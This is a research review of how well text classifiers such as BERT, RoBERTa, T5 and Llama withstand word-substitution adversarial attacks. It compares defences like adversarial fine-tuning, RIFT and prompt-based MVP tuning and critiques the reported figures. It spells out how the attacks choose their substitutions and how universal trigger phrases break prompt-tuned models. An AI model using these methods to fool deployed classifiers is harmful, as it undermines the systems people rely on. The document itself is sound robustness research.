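Training at a high temperature, the last row of the table, keeps a real gain of eight points over standard training with gradient normalisation. The high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so the model needs logits that are further apart to fit the labels, which leaves an attacker a wider gap to close. The method isn't reliable across datasets, though. On AG News, a training temperature of 20 lowered calibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%, but with a subset of 10,000 training texts it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%.

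### Retests on newer encoders

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) retested several of these defences on four encoders, using whole test sets and the default settings of the TextAttack library. The table gives the percentage accuracy on MR under TextFooler. BGE-M3 is a newer encoder that developers mostly use to compute text vectors for search.

| Encoder (parameters) | No defence | PGD | FreeLB | Temperature of 10 during training |
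|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (109 million) | 3.9 | 12.9 | 6.7 | 35.3 |
| RoBERTa (124 million) | 6.8 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 42.4 |
| DeBERTa (184 million) | 9.9 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 47.8 |
| BGE-M3 (567 million) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 41.1 |

Newer pretraining and greater size barely improved robustness by themselves here. BGE-M3 has five times as many parameters as BERT and scored 1.3 points higher without a defence. On the SST-2 review sentences, both models had 6.6% accuracy under TextFooler, but under TextBugger BGE-M3 had 38.0% and BERT 28.1%.

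A gain of about five points from high-temperature training is more believable than the 31 to 38 points in Wang and Lin's results. Wang and Lin describe no calibration before the attack, so their figures are probably inflated in the way Raina and colleagues warned about. With calibration, Raina and colleagues found much smaller gains from the same training temperature on the same reviews: from 21.0% to 25.9% for BERT, from 17.0% to 22.0% for RoBERTa and from 18.8% to 23.2% for DeBERTa. The two studies' baselines differ too much to compare the scores directly.

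The 90.6% under TextFooler that Bouri and Saoud report for their BERT-based model on IMDB needs the same check. They also probably took their scores for undefended BERT and ASCC from Li and colleagues, who may have attacked under different limits, which would make the comparison unreliable. The scores match exactly, and BERT's 10.3% is impossible on the 500 reviews Bouri and Saoud say they tested, because it would mean 51.5 correct answers.

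The weak results for PGD and FreeLB are consistent with the success of FreeLB++. Wang and Lin used five steps of 0.03 from a starting point within 0.05 of the original text, as did Raina and colleagues. The search therefore never went further than 0.2, and the norm limit of 1 had no effect. In this respect, both teams tested FreeLB++ with a short search, whereas Li and colleagues got their best AG News result with 30 steps.

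Raina and colleagues also found some evidence that a longer search gives real robustness. They trained DeBERTa with a variant of PGD that uses gradient normalisation, and varied the number of steps. With three steps, accuracy under PWWS was 61.1% before calibration and 23.1% after it. With seven, it was 40.1% before and 31.2% after, so apparent robustness fell while real robustness rose. But longer searches take more computation. In Wang and Lin's tests on RoBERTa, even five steps made training two to three times slower with FreeLB and four to ten times slower with PGD.

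## Adversarial fine-tuning of BERT and RoBERTa, and what it forgets

The eleven defences in the previous section all protected the same BERT model, so comparing them can't show how much a better pretrained model would have helped. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, with and without adversarial training, and ran the same attacks on every version. The two models share a basic design and are almost the same size, but RoBERTa's developers pretrained it for longer, on about ten times as much text.

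RoBERTa's better pretraining raised accuracy under the genetic attack by 3 to 4 points, while adversarial fine-tuning raised it by 28 to 39. Dong and colleagues also claim, on weaker evidence, that adversarial fine-tuning makes a model forget useful features from pretraining.

### The loss and the results

Their adversarial fine-tuning applies ASCC, the convex-hull defence described earlier, to the whole encoder. For a text x with label y and an altered version x̂, the loss is

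$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} = -\log q(y \mid F(x)) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid F(x)) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid F(\hat{x}))\big)$$

F(x) is the vector that the encoder computes for the text, and q is the set of class probabilities that the classification head derives from it. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the two predictions agree and grows as they move apart:

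$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{r_c}$$

Suppose the model gives a positive review a 0.90 probability of being positive and its altered version 0.60. The divergence is then 0.226. Dong and colleagues set β to 10 on IMDB, so the second term adds 2.26 to the loss and the first adds 0.105. Training therefore pushes the model much harder to treat the two versions alike than to become more certain about the original.

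The search for x̂ tries to maximize this divergence over the convex hull. It does not use the label, because a perturbation chosen using the label can reveal it, and the model may learn to rely on that clue instead of the text.

The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under the genetic attack, both in per cent. The attack success rate, calculated from these two figures, is in brackets. RIFT is Dong and colleagues' method, explained below. The attack uses the same settings as in their LSTM experiments and targets 1,000 texts per dataset. On SNLI, it alters only the second sentence.

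| Test set and model | Standard fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 93.1 → 38.1 (59%) | 78.1 → 74.8 (4%) | 78.3 → 77.2 (1%) |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 94.9 → 42.1 (56%) | 80.1 → 70.3 (12%) | 84.2 → 73.5 (13%) |
| SNLI, BERT | 89.2 → 40.1 (55%) | 79.4 → 75.7 (5%) | 80.5 → 77.5 (4%) |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 91.3 → 43.4 (52%) | 87.1 → 82.6 (5%) | 87.9 → 83.5 (5%) |

The clean accuracy of adversarially fine-tuned BERT on IMDB is uncertain. Dong and colleagues report 78.1% in one table and 74.6% in the appendix, without explaining the difference. The table in this report uses 78.1% because 74.6% would be lower than the accuracy under attack, which is impossible on the same set of texts.

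Without a defence, RoBERTa leads BERT by 4.0 points on IMDB and 3.3 on SNLI. The IMDB lead is not much larger than the variation between training runs, which is over two points for each model. After adversarial fine-tuning, RoBERTa leads by 6.9 points on SNLI but trails by 4.5 on IMDB. The order is the same under the PWWS attack, with RoBERTa at 79.9% and BERT at 72.9% on SNLI, and RoBERTa at 63.3% and BERT at 68.3% on IMDB.

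RoBERTa's lead on SNLI comes from its clean accuracy, which is 7.7 points higher than BERT's. The attack overturns about 5% of correct answers for both models. Better pretraining helps RoBERTa stay accurate under a demanding form of training, but doesn't make its correct answers harder to overturn. On IMDB, RoBERTa is again more accurate before the attack, but the attack lowers its accuracy by almost ten points. Dong and colleagues don't explain this drop. They changed RoBERTa's tokenizer, which normally splits rare words into pieces, so that it outputs one token per word. This may have hurt RoBERTa, but they made the same change on SNLI, where it did well.

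Adversarial fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy on IMDB by about 15 points for both models. A defended BERT therefore makes fewer errors overall than an undefended one only if attackers alter more than about 29% of the reviews. For RoBERTa on SNLI, where clean accuracy fell by 4.2 points, the threshold is about 10%. Dong and colleagues chose β to maximize accuracy under attack, so a smaller β would probably reduce clean accuracy less but also give less protection.

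BERT has a large advantage over small networks in ordinary training, but much smaller models do about as well with the same defence. On IMDB, the LSTM trained with ASCC withstood the genetic attack better than adversarially fine-tuned BERT and had higher clean accuracy (82.5% against 78.1%). In the earlier ASCC paper, Dong and colleagues also defended a bag-of-words model, which adds up word vectors and ignores their order. It scored 76.3% under the genetic attack on the full SNLI test set, against BERT's 75.7% on 1,000 examples.

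### The case for forgetting

Dong and colleagues attribute part of this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. Ordinary fine-tuning already moves a model away from its pretrained state. They argue that adversarial fine-tuning moves it further because the altered texts are unlike the pretraining text and training takes several times as many steps to converge. Losing the general language features learned in pretraining should also matter more here, since adversarial training tends to overfit the training set and those features would counteract that.

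Their direct evidence is a measurement on IMDB of how far the parameters θ travel from their pretrained values θ₀. The usual formula for such a relative distance is

$$\frac{\|\theta - \theta_0\|_2}{\|\theta_0\|_2}$$

The distance grew throughout adversarial fine-tuning. It was larger at the end of training with a higher β, which puts more weight on robustness and less on clean accuracy.

These measurements show that the model changes, but it could change a lot without losing anything useful, or lose a great deal through small changes to important parameters. Dong and colleagues make this point when they criticise older remedies for forgetting, calling parameter distance an imperfect proxy for a change in what the model computes. They did not test whether the adversarially trained models had become worse at grammar, word prediction or any other skill from pretraining.

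### How RIFT works

RIFT (robust informative fine-tuning) keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained encoder during fine-tuning. Let T be the vector the frozen copy computes for a text, S the vector from the model in training, and Y the label. RIFT aims to make S informative about both Y and T. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and the aim splits into two parts:

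$$I(S; Y, T) = I(S; Y) + I(S; T \mid Y)$$

The first part is the classification task. With H(Y) for the uncertainty about the label before the model sees the text, which the data fixes, it satisfies

$$I(S;Y) \ge H(Y) - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid s)\big]$$

Lowering the ordinary loss therefore raises this lower bound. RIFT uses the full loss given earlier, including its KL term, so that the predictions also withstand changes to the input.

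The second part asks how much S still reveals about the pretrained vector once the label is known. Calculating this exactly would require the joint distribution of two vectors with hundreds of dimensions, so Dong and colleagues use a contrastive estimate, which turns the problem into a matching task:

1. Take N training texts with the same label, and compute their pretrained vectors t₁ to t_N from the unaltered texts.
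2. Compute the vector ŝᵢ of the model in training from the altered version of text i.
3. Pass both kinds of vector through small extra networks, and score each pair by cosine similarity divided by 0.2. This gives a score f(ŝᵢ, tⱼ) between −5 and 5.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities, and reward the model for giving a high probability to the matching vector tᵢ.

The result is a lower bound on the mutual information:

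$$I(\hat{S};T \mid Y) \ge \log N + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{f(\hat{s}_i, t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f(\hat{s}_i, t_j)}}\right]$$

With eight texts, a model that retains no information about the pretrained vectors gives each candidate a probability of 1/8, so the bound is log 8 − log 8 = 0. A model that gives the right vector a probability of 0.5 every time has a bound of log 8 − log 2, or 1.39. Perfect matching would give log 8, or 2.08. Larger groups allow a higher bound, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size N.

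RIFT subtracts this bound from the loss with a weight α of 0.1 on IMDB and 0.7 on SNLI. If α is too large, the model learns the task less well. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 74.8% to 77.2% as α went from 0 to 0.1, then fell to 76.2% at 0.3.

The matching task compares only texts with the same label, to avoid a conflict with classification. Contrastive training pushes the vectors of different texts apart. If it compared all texts, it would spread positive reviews over the whole space, while the classifier needs them on one side. When Dong and colleagues removed the same-label restriction, accuracy under the genetic attack fell by 0.9 to 1.5 points. On SNLI with RoBERTa, it fell to 82.5%, no better than adversarial fine-tuning without the matching term.

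### Whether RIFT works by preventing forgetting

RIFT raised accuracy under the genetic attack by 0.9 to 3.2 points. The smallest gain, for RoBERTa on SNLI, is about as large as the variation between runs. For RoBERTa, the attack success rate hardly changed, so the gain came from higher clean accuracy, which rose from 80.1% to 84.2% on IMDB. This fits the forgetting account, since features that generalise well should also help on unaltered texts.

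Results from two older remedies for forgetting give this explanation less support. One penalises the distance between the current and pretrained parameters. If that distance caused the loss of robustness, the penalty should help, but it slightly lowered accuracy under the genetic attack for both models on both datasets. Under PWWS, it helped on IMDB and hurt on SNLI. The other, Mixout, randomly replaces parameters with their pretrained values during training. It raised accuracy by at most 0.7 points under either attack.

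RIFT's matching task also trains robustness directly, because the model must recognise the original text's pretrained vector from an altered version, and it scores better when substitutions barely change its own vector. Part of RIFT's gain could therefore come from this direct training rather than from reduced forgetting. Dong and colleagues could have separated the two effects by applying the matching task only to unaltered texts during adversarial fine-tuning, but they did not run this experiment. Without any adversarial training, their informative fine-tuning raised RoBERTa's clean accuracy on IMDB by only about 0.3 points.

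### A milder form of adversarial training

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* also compares BERT and RoBERTa with and without adversarial training, but its training is milder. Its method, A2T, attacks the current model before each of three training epochs until it has produced altered versions of 20% of the training texts. The model then trains on these and the originals with equal weight. To save time, the attack ranks words by gradient, which takes one pass through the model instead of one per word.

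The table gives attack success rates on IMDB in per cent, comparable only within a row. PSO is a particle swarm attack.

| Attack | BERT, standard | BERT, A2T training | RoBERTa, standard | RoBERTa, A2T training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 | 12.7 | 34.3 | 12.4 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 66.0 | 95.2 | 82.4 |
| BAE | 60.5 | 46.7 | 65.5 | 56.8 |
| PWWS | 87.5 | 70.9 | 96.6 | 84.4 |
| PSO | 43.8 | 16.5 | 34.8 | 12.9 |

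Undefended RoBERTa is harder to fool than BERT under two of these attacks and easier to fool under the other three. The PWWS result reverses the order Dong and colleagues found on the same dataset, although their version of PWWS took its substitutes from a different list. RoBERTa's extra pretraining therefore gives it no general advantage without a defence.

A2T training made both models more robust under all five attacks on IMDB, but it gave much less protection on other datasets. On the MR reviews, it lowered TextFooler's success rate against BERT only from 91.6% to 90.6%.

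Clean accuracy changed by about half a point at most, and usually rose. The models also did better on a related dataset in six of eight tests, for example on Yelp after training on IMDB. A model that had forgotten general features of language should have done worse on these related datasets. Adversarial fine-tuning evidently does not always cause the 15-point loss seen in Dong and colleagues' experiment. That loss more likely comes from training against the worst point in a large region with a heavy KL penalty.

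### Later tests of forgetting

Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, measured forgetting more directly than the RIFT paper and found the opposite effect. They fine-tuned BERT on four classification datasets, both normally and with PGD, the gradient-based search around the word vectors described earlier. They hid one word at a time and compared each model's predictions for the hidden word with those of the original BERT. Predictions from the models trained with 20 PGD steps stayed closer to the original than those from the normally trained models on all four datasets, and predictions from the models trained with a single step did so on three.

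The adversarially trained models also kept more grammatical knowledge. In one test, the model must choose a pronoun form that agrees with its noun. The original BERT chose correctly 95.3% of the time, and fine-tuning on AG News lowered this to 65.0% with standard training but only to 90.7% with PGD. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the size of the perturbations by the score on this kind of test, so the comparison favours PGD. However, on all four datasets, PGD also preserved more of the information needed to parse sentences.

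Their explanation is that standard fine-tuning lets a few words, such as "stunning" in a film review, dominate the vector for the whole text. The model can then neglect how the words relate to each other. Adversarial training weakens the influence of those words, so the model has to keep using the rest of the text. This fits BERT's dependence on a few words in the TextFooler experiments.

Both papers may be right about their own training methods. PGD made small shifts, both kinds of model trained for the same number of steps, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. Dong and colleagues trained against much larger changes. But Ebrahimi and colleagues measured the model's predictions, which are better evidence of forgetting than parameter distance. Their results rule out the general claim that adversarial fine-tuning causes more forgetting than standard fine-tuning.

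In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested how an extra round of fine-tuning affects ten models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 600 texts for one task, such as detecting gender bias, either directly or after training it on 12,000 texts for a related task. The extra round often raised clean accuracy but tended to make the models easier to attack. The average success rate of TextFooler and A2T against BERT on gender bias rose from 43.6% to 55.8%. Success rates rose in every training sequence for RoBERTa and in two thirds of the sequences for its larger version.

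Turbal and colleagues suggest forgetting as one possible cause and conclude that larger models resist the effect better, but the evidence on size is mixed. They trained the three largest models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so the method changed along with the size. These models were also no more robust to begin with. Without the extra round, the attacks succeeded on an average of 56% of texts for Gemma 2B and 50% for Phi-2, the largest model, compared with 47% for BERT and 41% for RoBERTa.

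They also trained BERT on three tasks in turn, with and without adversarial examples as 10% of the data. By the end, clean accuracy on the second task had fallen by 7.1 points without these examples and by 1.1 points with them. On the first task, it had fallen by 8.1 points without them and 6.0 points with them. Adversarial training again reduced forgetting, though this experiment measured forgetting of earlier tasks rather than of pretraining, and only in a single small model.

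Research on forgetting in larger models has mostly studied ordinary fine-tuning. *Learning from the Undesirable* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a small set of instructions lowered its score on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, from 62.9% to 52.6%. Its scores on most other tests changed by less than two points. Evidently, a model with eight billion parameters can still forget, though the damage can be confined to particular skills.

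The most direct remedy is to keep training on some of the original data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that this greatly reduces forgetting, and notes that language models can generate approximate samples of their pretraining text when the real data is unavailable. Dong and colleagues lacked the pretraining data, so they used the frozen encoder's vectors. Other methods restrict what fine-tuning can change. *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters* (Han, Pang and Wu, 2021) inserts small trainable layers into the pretrained network, and prompt-based fine-tuning does not use the randomly initialised classification head.

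## Fine-tuning with a prompt in place of a new output layer

The classification head is the only part of a fine-tuned encoder that is not pretrained. In RoBERTa, it starts with about 590,000 random weights, nearly all in a layer that maps the text's 768-number vector to another of the same length. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, by Mrigank Raman, Pratyush Maini and colleagues, makes the strongest case that pretraining already provides some robustness and that training with such a head loses part of it. They replaced the head with the pretrained word-prediction layer and used that to choose the class. This raised accuracy under attack by an average of 8 points without adversarial training, but TextFooler still overturned 41% to 50% of the correct answers.

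### Filling in a blank

MVP (model-tuning via prompts) turns classification into RoBERTa's pretraining task of predicting hidden words. It adds a template with a blank to the text and assigns an answer word to each class. With one of the templates for film reviews, the earlier example becomes "A slow film with a great cast. The statement is ___." The word-prediction layer scores every word in its vocabulary as a candidate for the blank, but MVP uses only the scores of the two answer words, "positive" and "negative".

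MVP repeats this with four templates and averages the scores. If T is the set of templates and A_c the set of answer words for class c, the score of the class is

$$s_c = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \max_{a \in A_c} z_t(a)$$

where z_t(a) is the score of the word a in the blank of template t. Suppose "positive" scores 5.2, 4.1, 6.0 and 4.7 in the four templates, and "negative" scores 3.9, 4.4, 3.1 and 2.6 (all invented). The second template alone would make the review negative, but the averages are 5.0 and 3.5, so the classifier labels it positive.

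Unlike plain prompting, MVP then fine-tunes all the model's weights on the full training set. Training takes about twice as much computation as standard fine-tuning, and the four templates make classification about 1.5 times slower than with a new output layer.

### Results under attack

Raman and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset and averaged the results over three training runs. Besides the datasets already described, they used MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and DBPedia, which has 14 topics. Attackers could change up to 30% of the words on AG News and up to 10% on the other datasets. Their adversarial training shifted the text's word vectors, but not the template's, in a single step of length at most 1.

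The table shows RoBERTa's clean accuracy and its accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent.

| Dataset | New head | New head, adversarial training | MVP | MVP, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.6 → 40.2 | 93.6 → 44.0 | 93.9 → 46.9 | 93.8 → 53.8 |
| AG News | 94.5 → 42.9 | 94.4 → 47.7 | 94.3 → 51.5 | 94.4 → 62.7 |
| BoolQ | 80.6 → 28.2 | 78.9 → 39.0 | 82.0 → 42.9 | 81.1 → 52.2 |
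| MRPC | 87.9 → 41.5 | 87.2 → 42.1 | 88.4 → 44.8 | 87.1 → 46.6 |
| DBPedia | 97.3 → 43.8 | 97.2 → 56.1 | 97.0 → 57.2 | 97.3 → 82.7 |

MVP also did better than the head under TextBugger, BERT-Attack and an attack that misspells words. It gained an average of 7.9 points across all four attacks and 8.3 across the three that replace words. The BERT-Attack results are weak evidence because the attacker had only 100 queries per text, and ranking the words in a 100-word passage would use every query.

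On SST-2, AG News and BoolQ, Raman and colleagues also tested three published defences that use a head: FreeLB++, InfoBERT and AMDA (called MixADA in the earlier comparison of defences). MVP by itself beat all three under every attack. Raman and colleagues report that MVP leads such defences by an average of 3.5 points, but its lead over the best defence in each test averages 2.7 points.

FreeLB++ may also have been at a disadvantage. For BERT on AG News, it raised accuracy under TextFooler by 6 points (from 37.5% to 43.5%) in the experiments of Raman and colleagues, who gave it 10 search steps, and by 32 points in those of Li and colleagues, who gave it 30. The undefended models scored so differently that the two tests can't have been identical, but MVP's gain in Raman and colleagues' test was only 9 points. It is therefore doubtful that MVP beats adversarial training at its best.

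Adversarial training works well with MVP. Across the five datasets and four attacks, it raised accuracy under attack by an average of 7.6 points for MVP and 5.0 for the model with a new output layer, with little change in clean accuracy. TextFooler still overturned 15% of the adversarially trained MVP model's correct answers on DBPedia and between 34% and 46% on the other four datasets.

### The random head

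One explanation for MVP's gain is that a random head damages the pretrained layers during fine-tuning. Let h be the text's vector, W the weights of a one-layer head, p the predicted probabilities and y the correct answer, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The loss L then changes with h according to

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = W^{\top}(p - y)$$

If the new output layer's weights W are random, the first updates push the representation h in an arbitrary direction, which alters the pretrained layers that produce it. RIFT adds a training term to try to preserve the pretrained features, whereas MVP avoids this source of damage by using a prompt instead of a new output layer.

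Raman and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the output layer step by step. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy, in percent, under TextFooler attack. "Fitted first" means they trained a layer on the frozen pretrained vectors before fine-tuning the whole model. The start vector, which a head normally takes as input, is the vector for a marker at the beginning of the text.

| Output layer | BoolQ | AG News |
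|---|---|---|
| Standard head: large random layer, then small random layer | 28.2 | 42.9 |
| Large random layer, then small layer fitted first | 33.9 | 44.2 |
| Small random layer only | 37.4 | 46.7 |
| Small layer only, fitted first | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| Word-prediction layer on the start vector | 36.5 | 47.2 |
| MVP, one template | 35.9 | 48.6 |
| MVP, four templates | 42.9 | 51.5 |
| MVP, four templates, unrelated answer words | 42.1 | 50.3 |

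Removing the large random layer improved accuracy by 9 points on BoolQ and 4 on AG News. MVP with one template did no better than the small random layer on BoolQ and only 1.9 points better on AG News, which is not much more than the variation between training runs. A small random layer therefore gives most of the benefit of a single prompt.

A large random layer can't explain the results for BERT, because BERT's standard head in these experiments was a single small layer, with about 1,500 weights for a two-class task. MVP still raised BERT's accuracy under attack by an average of 6.3 points on SST-2, AG News and BoolQ, compared with 8.1 for RoBERTa on the same datasets.

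### Averaging over templates

Some of the remaining gain comes from using several templates. On BoolQ, each of the four templates scored between 35.9% and 38.5%, and averaging them raised this to 42.9%. An attacker has to find substitutions that work against the average, so fooling one template may not be enough. Using several answer words per class helped further. With four per class, such as "false", "wrong", "incorrect" and "invalid", accuracy under TextFooler reached 46.1% on BoolQ and 54.0% on AG News.

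Averaging several predictions is a general way to make a classifier more stable, but the models with a head did not have this advantage. Raman and colleagues could have removed the difference by averaging the predictions of several separately trained heads. Without that comparison, 4 to 7 points of MVP's 15-point gain on BoolQ are weak evidence about the effect of pretraining.

### The match with pretraining

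Raman and colleagues' other explanation is that filling in a blank suits the model because it was pretrained on the same task. When RoBERTa started from random weights, MVP with one template scored 11.7% on BoolQ and 12.2% on AG News under TextFooler, slightly below the unpretrained model with a standard head described earlier. MVP's advantage evidently depends on pretraining. But this experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a model without pretraining has no learned features for a random head to damage.

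The wording of the prompt hardly matters. Unrelated answer words such as "jack" and "john" lowered accuracy under attack by about one percentage point, and the nonsense template "Ruby emerald ___" scored 36.8% on BoolQ, within the range of the sensible templates. With thousands of labelled examples, the model can learn to connect any word with any class. MVP's robustness therefore doesn't come from the model's prior knowledge of what "positive" or "true" means.

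If a new output layer keeps a model from using the robustness it gained in pretraining, removing that layer should help the better pretrained model more. This happened on BoolQ, where RoBERTa's lead over BERT under TextFooler grew from 6.4 points with a new output layer to 11.8 with MVP. On SST-2 and AG News, the lead changed by less than half a point.

The clearest evidence that MVP is more robust because it matches pretraining comes from small training sets. When trained on 5% of the AG News training texts, MVP was about as robust as a model with a new output layer trained on all of them. MVP models were also more robust than models with a new output layer at the same clean accuracy, so their advantage did not come only from classifying more of the original texts correctly.

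### Human readers

Graduate students in machine learning answered the questions for 250 BoolQ passages. TextFooler had altered 167 of these passages in ways that fooled the strongest model, which combined MVP with adversarial training. The students answered 85% of the unaltered questions correctly and 74% of the altered ones, and their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%. They suspected tampering in 29% of the altered passages and 6% of the unaltered ones.

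The 11-point drop suggests that roughly one successful attack in eight removed or obscured the right answer. Leaving those out would raise the model's accuracy under attack from 54% to about 58%, against 82% on unaltered text, so most of the errors appear to be real. Raman and colleagues emphasise that the students either found the altered passage suspicious or answered wrongly in 47% of cases. That figure overstates the problem, because the students also got 15% of the unaltered questions wrong, and a suspicious-looking passage can still have an obvious answer. The students saw no passages that had fooled a model with a head, so their answers can't show whether MVP forces attackers to distort the text more.

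### Attacks on prompts

To test MVP, Raman and colleagues' published code runs TextFooler directly against the prompt-tuned model instead of reusing texts that had fooled another model, so the attacker sees how each substitution changes the combined output. MVP also averages scores across templates, which gives the attacker more guidance than the votes that inflated SAFER's results.

The attacks were otherwise standard, and none used the model's gradients. Raina and colleagues found in their experiments that calibration exposed overconfident models. Raman and colleagues report no such calibration, so some of the gain could come from more extreme probabilities. The training settings also differed. MVP models trained on batches of 8 texts and models with a head on batches of 32, at the same learning rate, so MVP models received four times as many updates per pass through the data.

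An attacker could also exploit the closeness of prompt-based fine-tuning to pretraining. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched for short phrases that made the public RoBERTa model fail at predicting hidden words. They then added these phrases to the inputs of prompt-tuned classifiers, without needing access to the classifiers themselves. Five-word phrases overturned an average of 49.9% of correct answers on six datasets, compared with about 18% for random words. Similar phrases designed for models with a new output layer succeeded only 9% of the time. The attack inserts phrases, often as odd as "Videos Loading Replay", rather than substituting synonyms. Most of the classifiers also had only 16 training examples per class, and the attack weakened with more. Still, prompt-based fine-tuning can preserve weaknesses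 from pretraining along with useful features.

*COVER* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attacks the prompt template itself by altering its characters or words. This is a threat only if an attacker can edit the template, which the developer normally controls.

Prompts appear less helpful in few-shot experiments, in which the model trains on a handful of labelled examples. Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, tested encoders on AdvGLUE, a fixed set of altered texts checked by people. A prompt-tuned model with 64 examples per class lost 36.9% of its accuracy on these texts, while a model with a new output layer and the full training set lost 35.3%. Averaging models trained with different prompts reduced the loss to 27.2%, which again suggests that averaging helps. The results only partly bear on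 word substitution, because AdvGLUE includes rewritten sentences and texts written by people, and its texts were not designed to attack these particular models.

In the same experiments, pretraining had a large effect when the method stayed the same. On the altered SST-2 sentences, prompt-tuned RoBERTa-large scored 58.8% and prompt-tuned BERT-large scored 29.9%, although the two models are similar in size and differed by only 3.7 points on the original sentences. Size had a less consistent effect. As the encoder ALBERT grew from 12 to 235 million parameters, the share of accuracy it lost fell from 60% to 42% on SST-2 but stayed close to 38% on MultiNLI.

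### Decoder models

Most large language models are decoders, which predict the next word instead of filling in a blank. Raman and colleagues tested one small decoder, GPT-2, by placing the template at the end of the text and using the model's next-word scores. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy, in per cent, on clean text and under TextFooler.

| Training of GPT-2 | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| New head | 61.0 → 20.2 | 93.7 → 27.6 |
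| New head, adversarial training | 60.5 → 22.0 | 92.4 → 39.6 |
| MVP | 72.5 → 28.7 | 93.8 → 31.4 |
| MVP, adversarial training | 71.8 → 30.1 | 93.7 → 44.0 |

On AG News, adversarial training with a new output layer gained 12 points and MVP alone gained 4, whereas for RoBERTa MVP alone gained more. MVP did better on BoolQ, but mainly because it learned the task better. The attack success rate fell only from 67% to 60%.

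No published study seems to have replicated this comparison on a recent decoder under a word-substitution attack. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compares heads with instruction-based fine-tuning and finds that heads classify at least as well in most cases, but it measures performance only on ordinary texts. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) tests several kinds of classifier on randomly replaced tokens. Classifiers that generate text token by token were highly sensitive to this noise, while encoders with a head were steadier. Random replacements are a poor guide to attacks, but this result gives no reason to expect next-word prediction to be robust by itself. The advantage of fine-tuning without a head may also disappear in larger models. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that, in the OPT family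 of decoders, a head made the two smallest models easier to attack but made little difference from 1.3 billion parameters upwards.

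## One substitution attack on T5, OPT and Llama

Most of the classifiers discussed so far had fewer than 400 million parameters. In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran one synonym attack on fine-tuned models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. Within a family, larger models were usually harder to fool, but there were large exceptions. Differences between families were often much bigger, and the attack may account for some of them, since it seems to work poorly on certain models.

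### The models and the attack

The study covers three model families. T5 is an encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network turns the input into vectors and another writes an answer from them. OPT and Llama have only a decoder. Yang and colleagues put a question such as "Choose the sentiment of this review?" before each text and fine-tuned the models to answer in words rather than through a classification head. To save memory, they trained with LoRA and stored the weights as 8-bit numbers.

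The white-box attack derives from one that Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, designed for CNNs and LSTMs. Their attacker finds the nearest point at which the classifier's final layer would change its answer, using an algorithm called DeepFool. It then picks the synonym that moves the text's vector furthest towards that point. Yang and colleagues use the gradient of the loss on the generated answer as the direction instead. Each round has three steps:

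1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every word, averaging over the pieces if the model splits a word, and select a word with a strong influence on the loss.
2. Collect candidate replacements and discard those whose cosine similarity to the original word is below a threshold.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and keep the one that moves the text's vector furthest along the gradient.

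The attacker repeats this for N rounds. If e is the vector of the current text, eⱼ its vector with candidate j, and v the gradient, the third step compares the projections

$$p_j = \frac{(e_j - e)\cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

As an invented example, suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the attacker wants to replace "great" in a positive review. "Fine" shifts the text by (0.5, 0.5), "terrific" by (0.8, −0.6) and "superb" by (−1.0, −0.5). The projections onto v are 0.7, 0 and −1.0, so "fine" is the best choice. "Terrific" moves the text further, but at right angles to the gradient, so it should barely affect the loss.

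However, Yang and colleagues' formula selects the synonym with the largest absolute value. That would be "superb", which makes the model more certain of the right answer. Meng and Wattenhofer used the signed value and skipped a word if every synonym's value had the wrong sign. If Yang and colleagues' code follows their formula, their attack wastes some of its replacements.

Other details are unclear. Yang and colleagues say DeepFool identifies the candidate words, but it produces a direction, not a list of words. They give no value for the similarity threshold or N.

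### Success rates by size

The table shows the attack success rate in per cent.

| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | MRPC | AG News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60 million | 84.9 | 73.0 | 95.9 | 58.1 | 59.5 |
| T5, 220 million | 94.6 | 86.2 | 92.0 | 41.0 | 58.2 |
| T5, 770 million | 83.1 | 94.0 | 77.7 | 29.0 | 24.6 |
| T5, 3 billion | 64.4 | 84.4 | 87.4 | 21.0 | 13.2 |
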